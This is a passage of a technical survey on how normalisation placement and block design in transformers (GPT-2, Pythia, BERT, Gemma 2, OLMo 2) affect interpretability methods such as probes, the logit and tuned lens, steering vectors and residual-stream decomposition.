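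The probes' successes and failures varied far less across models than the best layer did. In all five models, the probes recovered links between nearby words more reliably than links between distant ones. They also did worse on grammatical relations in which many dissimilar words can act as the head (the word on which another depends). Both effects were similar in size in GPT-2 and GPT-J. The researchers also probed a model trained on sentences with their words in random order. There, the probes recovered at most 9.3% of the links, and the effect of distance almost vanished, so the method alone does not produce these patterns.

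### Four stages of inference

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) propose that language models first join neighbouring tokens into words and names, then build features of the text, from about halfway turn these features into candidate predictions, and finally remove features that no longer help. They compared GPT-2 models with 12 to 48 blocks, Pythia models with 24 or 32, and Microsoft's Phi models. They describe Phi as sequential, but other sources describe Phi-2 as parallel. It is therefore safer to leave Phi out when comparing block designs.

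Several measurements support the stages in both GPT-2 and Pythia. Early attention heads attend mostly to the previous five tokens, as expected if they are joining words. The logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction until about halfway through the layers. Neurons that promote particular next tokens become common after that point and are most frequent about 85% of the way through. Near the end, neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them.

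These are broad trends, and Lad and colleagues say the stages overlap and have fuzzy boundaries. A delay of one block would be about 3 or 4% of the depth of their Pythia models, too little to move a stage noticeably. The same stages can therefore appear in both designs even if individual steps happen in different layers.

Lad and colleagues also deleted single blocks and swapped neighbouring ones. Performance usually held up well, but deleting or moving the first block was catastrophic in both GPT-2 and Pythia. The researchers connect Pythia's result with its parallel design, which leaves the first MLP without context. But GPT-2 had the same problem even though its first MLP does receive context, so parallel blocks can't be the whole explanation.

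Swapping the last two blocks ruined Pythia's predictions but left most of GPT-2's intact. This weakens the claim that every model has the fourth stage, since Lad and colleagues list sensitivity to such swaps as one of its signs.

GPT-2 was also more robust overall. Lad and colleagues suspect this is because GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and encourages redundancy, and because each GPT-2 block has fewer parameters, so deleting one removes less. They acknowledge that they can't separate these causes from the difference in block design.

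Parallel models may be more sensitive to the order of their blocks than sequential models. Swapping two blocks in a sequential model keeps each attention sublayer connected to the MLP that follows it, because both move together. In a parallel model, information from attention has to reach an MLP in the next block, so swapping the two blocks breaks that connection.

*Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) offers some support for this. Pythia-6.9B was less robust than Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, two sequential models, especially when the researchers reordered the layers. Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2 7B both have 32 blocks and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so parameters per block are unlikely to explain the result. But the two models also differ in training data and MLP type. The paper doesn't mention block design as a possible cause, and it wrongly describes Pythia as having the same architecture as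 Meta's OPT-6.7B, which has sequential blocks and learned position vectors.

### An untested assumption

Some researchers use Pythia on the assumption that its block design makes little difference. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested methods that match a model's activations to the steps of a hypothetical algorithm. In one task, the model had to identify the indirect object, for example by completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They say they don't expect Pythia's parallel attention to affect the results strongly, but they report no test of this.

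The assumption is reasonable for their main argument, which doesn't depend on whether attention and the MLP run one after the other. They prove that a sufficiently flexible map can match almost any network to any algorithm, and they achieved a perfect match on this task even with randomly initialised language models.

Assuming that findings from sequential models hold in GPT-J and Pythia is riskier for claims about particular layers, because the block equations determine which sublayers can use one another's output. Claims about layers can also depend on the method of analysis. In a separate experiment on small networks, Sutter and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that the first layer was easiest to match to an algorithm, but that layer's advantage disappeared when they allowed more flexible maps.

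### Which claims carry over

Claims about what a model does, and in what order, have held up well in GPT-J and Pythia. In both designs, attention brings together the fragments of a word before MLPs combine them. In both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, MLPs at the subject help recall facts, which later attention carries to the end of the prompt. Claims about the exact layer or component have held up less well. The best layer for reading syntax moved from 63% to 29% of the depth, and two models of the same size used different heads and MLPs to compare numbers.

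We can't attribute these differences to parallel blocks, because none of the comparisons changes the block design alone. Kim and colleagues trained two 36-block models, one sequential and one parallel, which would allow a much better controlled test. Researchers could split the same words into fragments in both models and measure which MLP combines them. If both models use the method found in Llama 2, the parallel one should combine the fragments at least one block after the attention that delivers the first fragment.

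## What changes when the stream itself is normalised?

GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama normalise only the copy of the stream that enters a sublayer. The original transformer and BERT normalise the stream itself each time a sublayer has added to it. With x for the stream before a sublayer, f for the sublayer (attention or an MLP) and N for the normalisation step, the two designs are:

pre-norm: x′ = x + f(N(x))

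post-norm: x′ = N(x + f(x))

A post-norm model adds each sublayer's output to the stream, then normalises the sum. BERT-base has 12 blocks with two of these steps each, so its embedding passes through 24 of them. Each sublayer reads the stream as the model stores it, so a probe trained on x receives the same vector as the next sublayer. In GPT-2, a probe usually receives the raw stream, while the sublayer receives a normalised copy.

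### Why most language models are pre-norm

Developers moved the normalisation step mainly because deep post-norm models are hard to train. *Learning Deep Transformer Models for Machine Translation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared the two designs on English–German translation. With six layers in the encoder (the part that reads the source sentence), the two designs scored about the same on BLEU, a measure of translation quality (27.5 for post-norm and 27.1 for pre-norm). With 20 layers, the pre-norm model improved to 28.9 and the post-norm model failed to train.

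Their explanation concerns the gradient, which determines how each weight is updated. In a post-norm model, the gradient passes back through every normalisation step between the output and an early sublayer. Each step multiplies it by another term, and the product can shrink towards zero or explode. A pre-norm model also has a direct path along the stream that avoids these steps, but it needs one extra normalisation at the top because the sum of many unnormalised writes can become very large.

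Post-norm models are still harder to train at high learning rates. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SiameseNorm*, trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. At a low learning rate, post-norm reached an average perplexity of 12.61, compared with 11.21 for pre-norm. At 2.5 times that rate, pre-norm improved to 10.84 and post-norm diverged. DeepNorm, a post-norm variant that multiplies the stream by a constant before each addition, did train at the higher rate, reaching 11.47. When they doubled the rate again, DeepNorm diverged but pre-norm still trained.

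Most large language models are therefore pre-norm or close to it. Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 normalise each sublayer's output, but the stream is still a sum. Post-norm still matters because researchers have probed BERT and its relatives extensively, and because some networks outside language use it.

### What happens to an early write

To see what a post-norm stream contains, we can unroll the update as we did for GPT-2. Count sublayers instead of blocks, and write hₖ for the stream after sublayer k and wₖ for what that sublayer writes. The normalisation step that follows has gain γₖ and divides by σₖ. Leaving out the subtraction of the mean and the offset β for now, the first two steps are:

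h₁ = γ₁ ⊙ (h₀ + w₁) / σ₁

h₂ = γ₂ ⊙ (h₁ + w₂) / σ₂ = γ₂ ⊙ γ₁ ⊙ (h₀ + w₁) / (σ₂σ₁) + γ₂ ⊙ w₂ / σ₂

After n sublayers, the write from sublayer k is still in the stream, in the form

(γₙ ⊙ … ⊙ γₖ) ⊙ wₖ / (σₙ × … × σₖ)

The model multiplies a layer's write by the gain of that layer's normalisation and of every later one, and divides it by the corresponding scales. These scales depend on the whole stream vector, so they differ between tokens, and the same write can shrink much more at one token than at another.

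Suppose all gains are 1 and each write is perpendicular to the stream and half its length. By Pythagoras, each addition makes the stream √1.25 ≈ 1.12 times longer, and the normalisation step then divides it by the same factor. After 24 steps, a write from the first sublayer has shrunk to 1.25⁻¹² ≈ 7% of its original size. If the writes at another token are a quarter as long as the stream, 48% of the first write is left.

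Researchers can still split a post-norm activation into contributions from individual sublayers, but they have to record every σ during the run and use it, along with the gains, to rescale each earlier write. In GPT-2, they can add up the writes without rescaling them.

### Only the gains change the coordinates

The 7% sounds worse than it is. Dividing the whole stream by one number shrinks all its parts equally and leaves its direction unchanged. If all gains are 1, we can undo every division by multiplying the stream by all the scales so far:

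gₖ = (σ₁ × … × σₖ) hₖ

Substituting this into the post-norm update gives

gₖ = gₖ₋₁ + (σ₁ × … × σₖ₋₁) wₖ

This is a plain sum, like a pre-norm stream. The factor in front of wₖ is the root mean square of gₖ₋₁ if the model starts from a normalised embedding, as BERT does. A post-norm model with unit gains is therefore equivalent to a pre-norm model whose sublayers write longer vectors as the stream gets longer. The two streams point in the same direction at every depth.

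Learned gains break this equivalence because they stretch some coordinates more than others. If one coordinate has a gain of 1.1 at each of 24 steps and another has a gain of 0.9, the first grows to 9.8 times its original size and the second shrinks to 0.08 times its original size. A direction that began as an equal mix of the two would turn by almost 45 degrees, even if no sublayer added anything to the stream. Real gains vary from step to step, so their effects may partly cancel.

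In a post-norm model, the gain acts on the stream itself, so a direction written in block 3 may have different coordinates in block 10. A probe trained at one layer could therefore fail at another because of the gains alone. In a pre-norm model, the direction keeps the same coordinates because the gain acts only on the copy of the stream that each block reads.

Normalising the stream also limits a simplification that works for GPT-2, where researchers can merge each gain into the matrix that follows it. In a post-norm model, the normalisation step's output goes to the next sublayer and also continues along the stream, so no single matrix can absorb the gain on both routes. For the same reason, we cannot rotate the stream freely without changing the model's behaviour, so individual coordinates may mean more in BERT than in GPT-2.

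The mean and the offset complicate the formula but don't change this picture. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation. Each offset β acts like a small write that is the same for every token when it enters the stream, but later scales shrink it by different amounts at different tokens.

### Why a pre-norm stream grows

Nothing in a pre-norm model limits the length of the stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) explains why it tends to grow. Every sublayer receives a normalised input, so before training, sublayers of the same kind write vectors of about the same expected length at every depth. As these writes add up, the stream tends to get longer, and each new write tends to change its direction less. Training could compensate by giving later sublayers larger weights, but most developers use weight decay, which penalises large weights.

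We can compare this with post-norm in the earlier example. Let the stream start at length 1 and let all 24 writes have length 0.5, each at a right angle to the stream. The table gives the length of several terms as a share of the final stream's length. (The shares don't add up to 100%, because lengths at right angles combine by their squares.)

| Term | Post-norm, unit gains | Pre-norm |
|---|---|---|
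| Embedding | 7% | 38% |
| First write | 3% | 19% |
| Twelfth write | 12% | 19% |
| Last write | 45% | 19% |

The post-norm stream consists mostly of recent writes, while the pre-norm stream contains all 24 writes in equal measure. Later writes to the pre-norm stream still change the next sublayer's input less than early ones do, because the stream is longer by the time they are added. The first write was added to a stream only twice its own length and turned it by 27 degrees, while the last turned it by 11 degrees.

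Trained models can write vectors of different lengths. Csordás and colleagues measured these lengths in Llama 3.1 70B on ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions.

Csordás and colleagues divided the length of each block's total write by the length of the stream it entered. This ratio was fairly constant through the first half of the model. It dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few blocks.

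The first half doesn't fit the simple account, in which later writes count for less and less. If the ratio stays constant while the stream grows, the writes must grow in proportion, so these blocks behave more as the table's post-norm column describes. Li and colleagues found that the stream grew near-exponentially in their pre-norm models, which also requires the writes to grow. Equal-sized writes at right angles to each other would make the stream grow only with the square root of their number.

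Equal writes would make the ratio fall gradually, so the sudden drop near the middle must also have another cause. Csordás and colleagues found that the direction of the writes changes at the same depth. For much of the first half, the blocks tend to write against the stream's current direction, which suggests that they are erasing information. In the second half, they mostly reinforce what is already there.

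A block with a small ratio can still matter. When the researchers skipped blocks in the second half, the computations in later blocks changed little, but the final prediction worsened about as much as when they skipped earlier blocks. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction for the current token. The logit lens supports this conclusion, since its output starts to approach the model's final answer at about the depth where the ratio drops.

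The length of the embedding also matters. In a pre-norm model trained by Li and colleagues, the stream started at a length of only about 2, so even moderate writes could soon outweigh the embedding. When they normalised the embedding once, its length rose to about 45 and the stream's length changed less over the early layers, but perplexity got worse by 0.4. A short embedding may therefore help the model, perhaps because early blocks can replace it easily.

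### Lengths in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama

The length of the stream also differs a great deal between models. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied two-digit addition and multiplication in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which are all pre-norm and have vectors of 4,096 numbers. They read the stream at the final "=" sign, at five layers of similar relative depth.

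At each of these layers, the stream was 4.8 to 20.1 times as long in GPT-J and Pythia as in Llama. It grew faster in Llama, by a factor of 8.8 between layers 4 and 28, compared with 3.7 in Pythia over the same layers and 3.1 in GPT-J between layers 4 and 24.

Comparing GPT-J and Pythia, which have parallel blocks, with Llama, which has sequential ones, gives only weak evidence that block design causes the difference, because the models also differ in their training and type of normalisation. More importantly, the overall scale of a pre-norm stream is arbitrary. If we multiplied the embedding and every vector that a sublayer writes by 10, the whole stream would be ten times as long. Every normalisation step would divide the 10 out, and the model would make the same predictions, apart from the effect of the tiny constant that developers add to σ to avoid dividing by zero. We therefore can't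 infer anything about what GPT-J computes from a longer stream alone.

The stream's length does affect interventions. Suppose a steering vector is as long as Llama's stream and at a right angle to it. Adding it turns the stream by 45 degrees. A vector of the same length, also at a right angle, would turn a stream 4.8 times as long by 12 degrees, and one 20.1 times as long by 3. A researcher who used the same strength in all three models could conclude that GPT-J and Pythia are harder to steer, when the vector was smaller relative to their streams.

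Comparing layers within one model has the same problem. A vector that turns Llama's stream by 45 degrees at layer 4 would turn it by about 6 degrees at layer 28. If a researcher scales the steering vector to a fixed length and tries it at every layer, the early layers have an advantage unrelated to where the model represents the behaviour. Using the raw difference between average activations at each layer avoids part of this problem, because that difference usually grows with the stream. Stating the strength as a fraction of the stream's average length at that layer and token is safer.

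In a post-norm model, the stream's length depends mainly on the gain and offset of the latest normalisation step. This makes a fixed strength for an added vector easier to compare across layers, though the gains can still differ. The vector goes through every later normalisation step, so it shrinks like anything else written to the stream early.

The Euclidean distance between two activations grows with the length of the stream vectors, so a larger distance at layer 28 than at layer 4 doesn't mean that the model separates the two inputs better there. Cosine similarity avoids this problem because it ignores vector length. It also better reflects what a pre-norm sublayer receives after normalisation.

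### Whether probes need normalised activations

In a pre-norm model, researchers can train a probe on the raw stream or on the normalised copy that the next sublayer reads. Vigneaux and colleagues trained syntax probes on both in GPT-2 and found almost equal accuracy (77.55% for the raw stream and 77.41% for the copy, each at its best reading point). The equations help explain why.

The probe applies a linear map B to the difference between two words' vectors, B(xᵢ − xⱼ). The offset β cancels in the difference, and B can absorb the gain and the subtraction of the mean because both are fixed linear operations. No fixed map can reproduce the division by σ, because σ differs between words. The experiment therefore measures how much the probe depends on differences in length between the words' vectors.

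The probes scored half a percentage point lower on the normalised copy than on the raw stream, averaged over all reading points. The gap exceeded 1.5 points only at the deepest reading points, where the raw stream's vectors grow sharply in length. Differences in vector length between tokens therefore matter little for syntax in GPT-2, except near the output.

This suggests that probing can work on post-norm models too, as long as researchers train a new probe at every layer, because each probe can adjust to how the gains have changed the coordinates up to that point. But the GPT-2 test normalises a copy only once and trains a separate probe for it, so it doesn't show how well a single probe or steering vector would carry over between layers of a post-norm model such as BERT.

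Kumar and colleagues ran a similar but more demanding check. They looked for geometric shapes, such as a helix or a torus, in how activations represent a quantity such as the last digit of an answer. They then removed the directions that encode related quantities, such as the digits being added, to see whether the evidence for the shape came from those instead. With raw activations, 18% of the shapes passed this test, compared with 19% when every activation was rescaled to length 1.

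Rescaling had a somewhat larger effect on a causal measure. When Kumar and colleagues erased only the directions that a shape occupies, the drop in accuracy was 64% of the drop from erasing everything the probe had found. After rescaling, it was 57%. The shapes therefore don't depend much on length, but their share of the probe's effect may depend on it slightly.

### The logit lens in a chess network

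The logit lens is harder than a probe to transfer to a post-norm model, because it has no training step that could absorb the gains. In a pre-norm model, applying the lens at layer l is the same as deleting every later write, so the stream reaches the final normalisation and the output matrix unchanged. In a post-norm model, deleting the later writes still leaves the later normalisation steps, and applying only the last one would omit the gains of all the others.

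*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) adapts the lens to Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine built around a neural network. The version studied has 15 post-norm blocks with DeepNorm scaling, treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and outputs a probability for every legal move. The adapted lens sets all later writes to zero but keeps the later normalisation steps, without their offsets.

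In the unrolled equation, repeated division by σ doesn't change the stream's direction, so the adapted lens mainly multiplies each coordinate by the product of the later gains. If those gains were all 1, it would give almost the same result as the ordinary lens.

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the decoded moves made sense by running matches between layers and calculating Elo ratings, where a higher number means stronger play. Moves decoded from the input embedding had a rating of 351. The rating rose to 993 after the sixth block and only slightly more, to 1,117, by the twelfth, then reached 1,670 after the fourteenth and 2,268 for the full network. The decoded moves also seemed to reflect recognisable chess ideas, such as greedy captures in early layers and checks in later ones.

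The adapted lens clearly extracts something meaningful from a post-norm stream, but these ratings don't measure how much worse the ordinary lens would be. We also can't determine from them why the middle layers play so poorly. The network may not have found good moves by then, or it may represent them in a format that the final layers still have to convert. The ranking of moves in the early and middle layers had almost no correlation with the final ranking, which is compatible with both explanations.

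In puzzles with one clearly winning move, the lens often showed the correct solution in an intermediate layer, even though the full network then chose a different move. Sandmann and colleagues think the late layers override the solution because they are biased towards safer moves. They steered the network away from concepts such as king safety and recovered 71.7% of these lost solutions.

The lens itself probably did not cause this result. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the correct solution was still present after the last attention sublayer, so the final MLP must have replaced it. Only one normalisation step remains at that point, so the lens has very little left to approximate.

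### Pre-norm models where the logit lens fails

The logit lens has failed in several pre-norm models, although so far it has seemed to suit them and to need repair in post-norm ones. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports poor results for GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M, which are all pre-norm. The researchers designed their comparison around pre-norm models and left out OPT-350M because it is post-norm.

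In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even when the researchers kept the model's last block as part of the lens. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often the token the model had just read, which is rarely a plausible next word.

In GPT-Neo, the lens also had a systematic bias. Averaged over a large amount of text, it gave some tokens much more probability than the model's final output did. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias at around 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the average outputs of Pythia-160M and the much larger Pythia-12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

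The placement of normalisation can't explain these failures, since GPT-2 is also pre-norm and the lens works reasonably well there. Belrose and colleagues give two reasons why the lens can fail when the stream is a plain sum.

The first is that the lens replaces all later writes with zero, but their average may be far from zero. For example, later blocks might always add roughly the same vector, and the output matrix might rely on it. Removing that vector would give the output matrix an input unlike any it received in training.

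The second reason is that layers can use different directions for the same information. Belrose and colleagues compared how the coordinates vary together at different layers of Pythia-12B and found that the pattern drifts steadily with depth. At layer 4, two coordinates also began to vary so much that they dominated the comparison. The final layer often differed sharply from the ones before it, so its output matrix can decode earlier activations incorrectly. Because the stream is a plain sum, an early write always stays in it, but a later block can still copy that information into a new direction for the output.

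The tuned lens addresses both problems. It computes LogitLens(Aₗxₗ + bₗ), where the offset bₗ approximates the average of the missing writes and the matrix Aₗ maps directions at layer l to the corresponding directions at the final layer. Training these maps took only 250 steps.

This substantially reduced the bias and lowered perplexity in every model family tested, including GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT. A translation trained for one layer usually worked almost as well at neighbouring layers. It worked less well as the two layers' patterns of variation differed more, as we would expect if drift were part of the problem.

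The tuned lens might find information that the model never uses. To check this, Belrose and colleagues looked for the directions that mattered most to the lens at layer 18 of Pythia-410M and erased them from the stream one at a time. The directions that affected the lens most also tended to affect the model's own output most (a rank correlation of 0.89). They found no direction important to the lens but unimportant to the model.

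The choice of lens can determine whether a finding appears to hold in another model family. Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens on prompts whose worked examples contained wrong answers. Predictions decoded from intermediate layers were often more accurate than the final ones, as if the later layers had followed the bad examples. The method was unusable for BLOOM and GPT-Neo because the logit lens decoded their activations so poorly. Belrose and colleagues later used the tuned lens and found a similar pattern in one BLOOM model and two GPT-Neo models, with accuracy peaking at an early layer and falling to chance by the last.

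## What changes when each sublayer's output is normalised?

Gemma 2, from Google, and OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalise at a point where neither GPT-2 nor BERT does. The sublayer computes its result, a normalisation step rescales that result, and only then does the model add it to the stream. Gemma 2 also normalises the sublayer's input, as GPT-2 does, but OLMo 2 does not. With N₁ to N₄ for separate steps, each with its own gain, the equations are:

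Gemma 2:

mₗ = xₗ₋₁ + N₂(Attnₗ(N₁(xₗ₋₁)))

xₗ = mₗ + N₄(MLPₗ(N₃(mₗ)))

OLMo 2:

mₗ = xₗ₋₁ + N₁(Attnₗ(xₗ₋₁))

xₗ = mₗ + N₂(MLPₗ(mₗ))

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) gives the MLP's input in the last equation as xₗ₋₁, which, taken literally, would make OLMo 2 a parallel model. This is probably a mistake, since *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) analyses 14 models, including OLMo-2-1B, and treats only Phi-2 as parallel.

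### Confusing names

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, coined "peri-norm" for normalisation on both sides of a sublayer. They count OLMo 2 as an example, but Walsh and colleagues state that OLMo 2 normalises outputs instead of inputs, and call this "reordered norm". Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, groups OLMo 2 and its successor OLMo 3 with "other post-norm designs". OLMo 2 does normalise after the sublayer, but no block normalises the stream itself, so early writes don't shrink with depth the way a reader who knows post-norm from BERT would expect.

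The names in the code are no safer. The same name can refer to steps in different places:

| Name in the code | Llama and Qwen | Gemma 2 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `post_attention_layernorm` | MLP input | attention output | attention output |
| `pre_feedforward_layernorm` | absent | MLP input | absent |
| `post_feedforward_layernorm` | absent | MLP output | MLP output |

Reblitz-Richardson detects output normalisation by looking for the last of these names, which works for both families. Vicidomini requires both feedforward names, so it identifies Gemma 2 but would miss OLMo 2.

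### A plain sum of normalised writes

In both families, the residual stream is still a plain sum, so earlier writes don't have to be rescaled as they do in BERT. But each write is now a normalised vector, so its length is determined differently.

RMSNorm turns a sublayer's raw output a into γ ⊙ a / rms(a), where rms is the root mean square. If every gain in γ is 1, the result has length √d, where d is the number of entries in the vector. In OLMo 2 7B, d is 4,096, so every write would have length 64, whatever the token or block. Learned gains change this length, but they are the same for all tokens. The length of a sublayer's write can therefore vary between tokens only when the raw output shifts towards entries with larger or smaller gains.

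In GPT-2, an attention sublayer with no relevant information to add can write a vector close to zero. In Gemma 2 or OLMo 2, the normalisation step would enlarge that vector to full length. The vector can still be harmless if it points in directions that don't affect later sublayers, but a researcher can't tell from its length that the sublayer added little useful information. Only an output of exactly zero stays zero, so deleting a whole sublayer works as usual, as Vicidomini notes.

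Because the gain stretches particular coordinates of whatever enters the stream, individual coordinates may mean more than they do in GPT-2, as in BERT.

### Heads share one denominator

The normalisation step acts on the sum of all the heads' outputs in an attention sublayer. Each head's contribution to the stream is its own output divided by the root mean square of that sum, so the contribution also depends on the other heads' outputs.

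Suppose a stream has two coordinates, an attention sublayer has two heads, and the gains are 1. Head A always outputs (3, 0). The table shows what head A contributes to the stream for different outputs of head B.

| Head B's output | RMS of the sum | A's contribution | B's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2.12 | (1.41, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 4) | 3.54 | (0.85, 0) | (0, 1.13) |
| (0, 12) | 8.75 | (0.34, 0) | (0, 1.37) |
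| (−2, 0) | 0.71 | (4.24, 0) | (−2.83, 0) |

Head A's output is the same in every row, but its contribution varies by a factor of 12. The contribution is largest when B nearly cancels A's output, because normalisation scales up the small remainder.

Deleting a head also has a different effect than in GPT-2. If B outputs (0, 4) and we set it to zero, GPT-2 would subtract exactly B's write from the stream. Here, the deletion removes B's 1.13 from the second coordinate and also raises the first from 0.85 to 1.41, because the normaliser now divides A's output by a smaller number. Measuring B's effect by deleting it would include this increase, while splitting the stream into contributions would not.

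The neurons of an MLP share a denominator in the same way. Vicidomini had to deal with this when comparing how Gemma 2's MLPs respond to true and false versions of a sentence. Let P be the MLP's raw output along the direction of interest, weighted by the gain, and let s be 1/rms. The MLP's contribution is sP, and the difference between the two sentences splits exactly into two parts:

Δ(sP) = s̄ ΔP + P̄ Δs

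Bars denote averages over the two sentences. The first part comes from a change in the MLP's output, and the second from a change in how strongly the normalisation step scaled it. If P is 3 for both sentences but s is 0.4 for one and 0.2 for the other, the contributions are 1.2 and 0.6, even though the MLP's raw output along this direction is the same. In a pre-norm model, the second part is always zero.

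### Two sums that failed

Many tools that split the residual stream into contributions read each sublayer's raw output. This is correct for Llama and Qwen, but it misses the output normalisation in Gemma 2 and OLMo.

Reblitz-Richardson encountered this in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct when looking for the heads and MLPs that write the direction separating refusals from compliance. The analysis summed the embedding and the raw outputs of all heads and MLPs along this direction, then divided the total by the amount present in the stream. The ratio should have been 1 but was 3.05. An automatic check accepted this value because it only required a ratio of at least 0.90. Multiplying each raw output by γ/rms(a), with the root mean square recorded in the same run, brought the ratio to 0.9999. The revised check also rejects ratios above 1.10.

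The mistake distorted the components' relative contributions as well as the total. The MLPs' share of the write was 0.23 before the correction and 0.384 after it. If both are shares of their respective totals, the raw outputs overstated the MLPs' contribution about 1.8 times and everything else about 3.8 times. Dividing every contribution by 3.05 to correct the total would therefore still have underestimated the MLPs' contribution.

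Reblitz-Richardson warns of a threefold overshoot in models with reordered norm generally, but the factor comes from a single model. The scale of a raw output is as arbitrary in these models as the scale of a pre-norm stream. Multiplying a sublayer's output matrix by 10 would make its raw output ten times as long but leave the model's behaviour practically unchanged. The naive sum could therefore overshoot or undershoot by any amount in another OLMo model.

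Vicidomini made a similar check on Gemma 2, comparing the sum of the attention and MLP outputs in each block with the actual change in the stream. With raw outputs, the median relative error was 0.94, so the discrepancy was almost as large as the change. Reading the vectors after the output normalisation reduced the error to 8.0 × 10⁻⁸, which is rounding error. Gemma 2 also stores the gain γ as a difference from 1, so the correct multiplier is 1 + γ rather than γ.

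Either mistake can lead to wrong claims about which head or MLP wrote something to the stream. Neither affects methods that use the stream itself, such as probing xₗ, patching it or adding a steering vector, because these use the actual vector that the model passes from layer to layer.

### OLMo 2 reads the stream at its raw scale

In GPT-2 and Gemma 2, doubling the length of the residual stream vector leaves the next sublayer's input almost unchanged. In OLMo 2, it doubles the input, because the model doesn't normalise the stream before the sublayer. A probe trained on xₗ in OLMo 2 therefore receives the same vector as the next attention sublayer, as in BERT.

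OLMo 2 normalises queries and keys before computing the attention scores (a step called QK-norm), so the length of a token's stream vector hardly affects where a head attends. It does affect the head's output, because the values come from the raw stream. A token whose stream vector is four times as long contributes four times as much at the same attention weight, other things being equal. In a pre-norm model, both tokens would count about equally. If the stream vectors of all tokens doubled in length, the output normalisation would cancel the change.

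Output normalisation can't cancel the effect of the stream's scale on the MLP, because the MLP isn't linear. Its gate applies the function z · sigmoid(z) to each neuron's input. For two neurons with inputs 1 and −1, the results are 0.73 and −0.27. If the stream doubles, the inputs become 2 and −2, and the results become 1.76 and −0.24. The first result is then 7.4 times as large as the second in magnitude, up from 2.7 times, so the MLP's output points in a different direction.

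A steering vector added along the stream's direction changes only the stream's length. This would barely affect the next sublayer in GPT-2 or Gemma 2, but it could change the next MLP's output in OLMo 2. It is still sensible to state a steering vector's strength relative to the stream, but in OLMo 2 the absolute length also matters.

### Growth of the stream

Developers normalise outputs mainly to make training more stable. Kim, Lee and colleagues tested whether it does by training matched models with post-norm, pre-norm and peri-norm. The models had 400 million, 1.5 billion or 3.2 billion parameters, excluding embeddings. They trained each on 30 billion tokens with five random seeds, and searched over a range of learning rates.

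At 1.5 billion parameters, the peri-norm models reached an evaluation loss of 3.18, compared with 3.29 for pre-norm and 5.38 for post-norm. They also had the highest average benchmark score, at 56.6%, compared with 53.7% for pre-norm and 45.5% for post-norm. Their results varied less between seeds than those of the pre-norm models. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation was 0.21 points, compared with 1.22 for pre-norm.

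The researchers also tracked the variance of the stream's entries, which is roughly the stream's squared length divided by d. In an untrained pre-norm model, the variance increases linearly with depth. During training, this growth became exponential, while in post-norm models the variance stayed roughly constant. Li and colleagues also found near-exponential growth in other pre-norm models.

They found more moderate growth in peri-norm models, and explain it by the fixed size of each write. If every write has about the same variance β₀, then

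Var(xₗ₊₁) ≈ Var(xₗ) + β₀

with l counting sublayers. The variance then grows linearly, provided that writes are roughly perpendicular to the stream. In OLMo 2 7B, which has 32 blocks and so 64 writes, unit gains would give the writes a combined length of 64 × √64 = 512 if they were all at right angles. If they all pointed the same way, the combined length would be 4,096.

Learned gains could still produce exponential growth if they increased steadily from layer to layer. But output normalisation prevents a single sublayer from adding an enormous vector at a few tokens, because the gains limit the size of every write. Such writes are a likely source of *massive activations*, which are extreme values in a few coordinates of pre-norm streams.

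Measurements by Reblitz-Richardson are consistent with this. In two pre-norm models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, a single coordinate accounts for 59% and 32% of the stream's variance, respectively. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which normalises each sublayer's output, the largest share is 1.4%. These are only three models, and they differ in much more than normalisation, so the comparison can't establish that normalisation causes the difference.

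The difference still affects how researchers should compare directions. In Qwen, two directions extracted from different sets of moral statements had a cosine similarity of 0.90, largely because both included the dominant coordinate. Even random directions with the same pattern of variation as Qwen's activations lay almost entirely within the subspace under study. Reblitz-Richardson therefore divided each coordinate by its standard deviation first. Without that correction, the same cosine similarity could indicate a shared concept in OLMo and a shared outlier in Qwen.

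However, peri-norm doesn't give different models a common scale. Vicidomini measured how far an MLP's write separates true from false statements, at the block where truth is easiest to read. The average separation was 3.843 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.021 in OLMo-2-1B, a ratio of about 180. Dividing each by the spread between statements gives 0.94 and 0.14, a ratio of less than 7, so most of the apparent difference came from the models' different scales.

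### Layers that undo the previous layer's work

Even if a write stays in the stream at its original size, a later layer can cancel it. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that this happens systematically between neighbouring blocks. For every pair of blocks, they measured the cosine similarity between the total vectors the two blocks add, averaged over about 100,000 tokens.

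Neighbouring blocks tended to oppose each other, with an average similarity of about −0.2 and values as low as −0.4. If two neighbouring writes have the same length, a similarity of −0.2 means that the second removes a fifth of the first. This opposition was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. Blocks further apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced each other.

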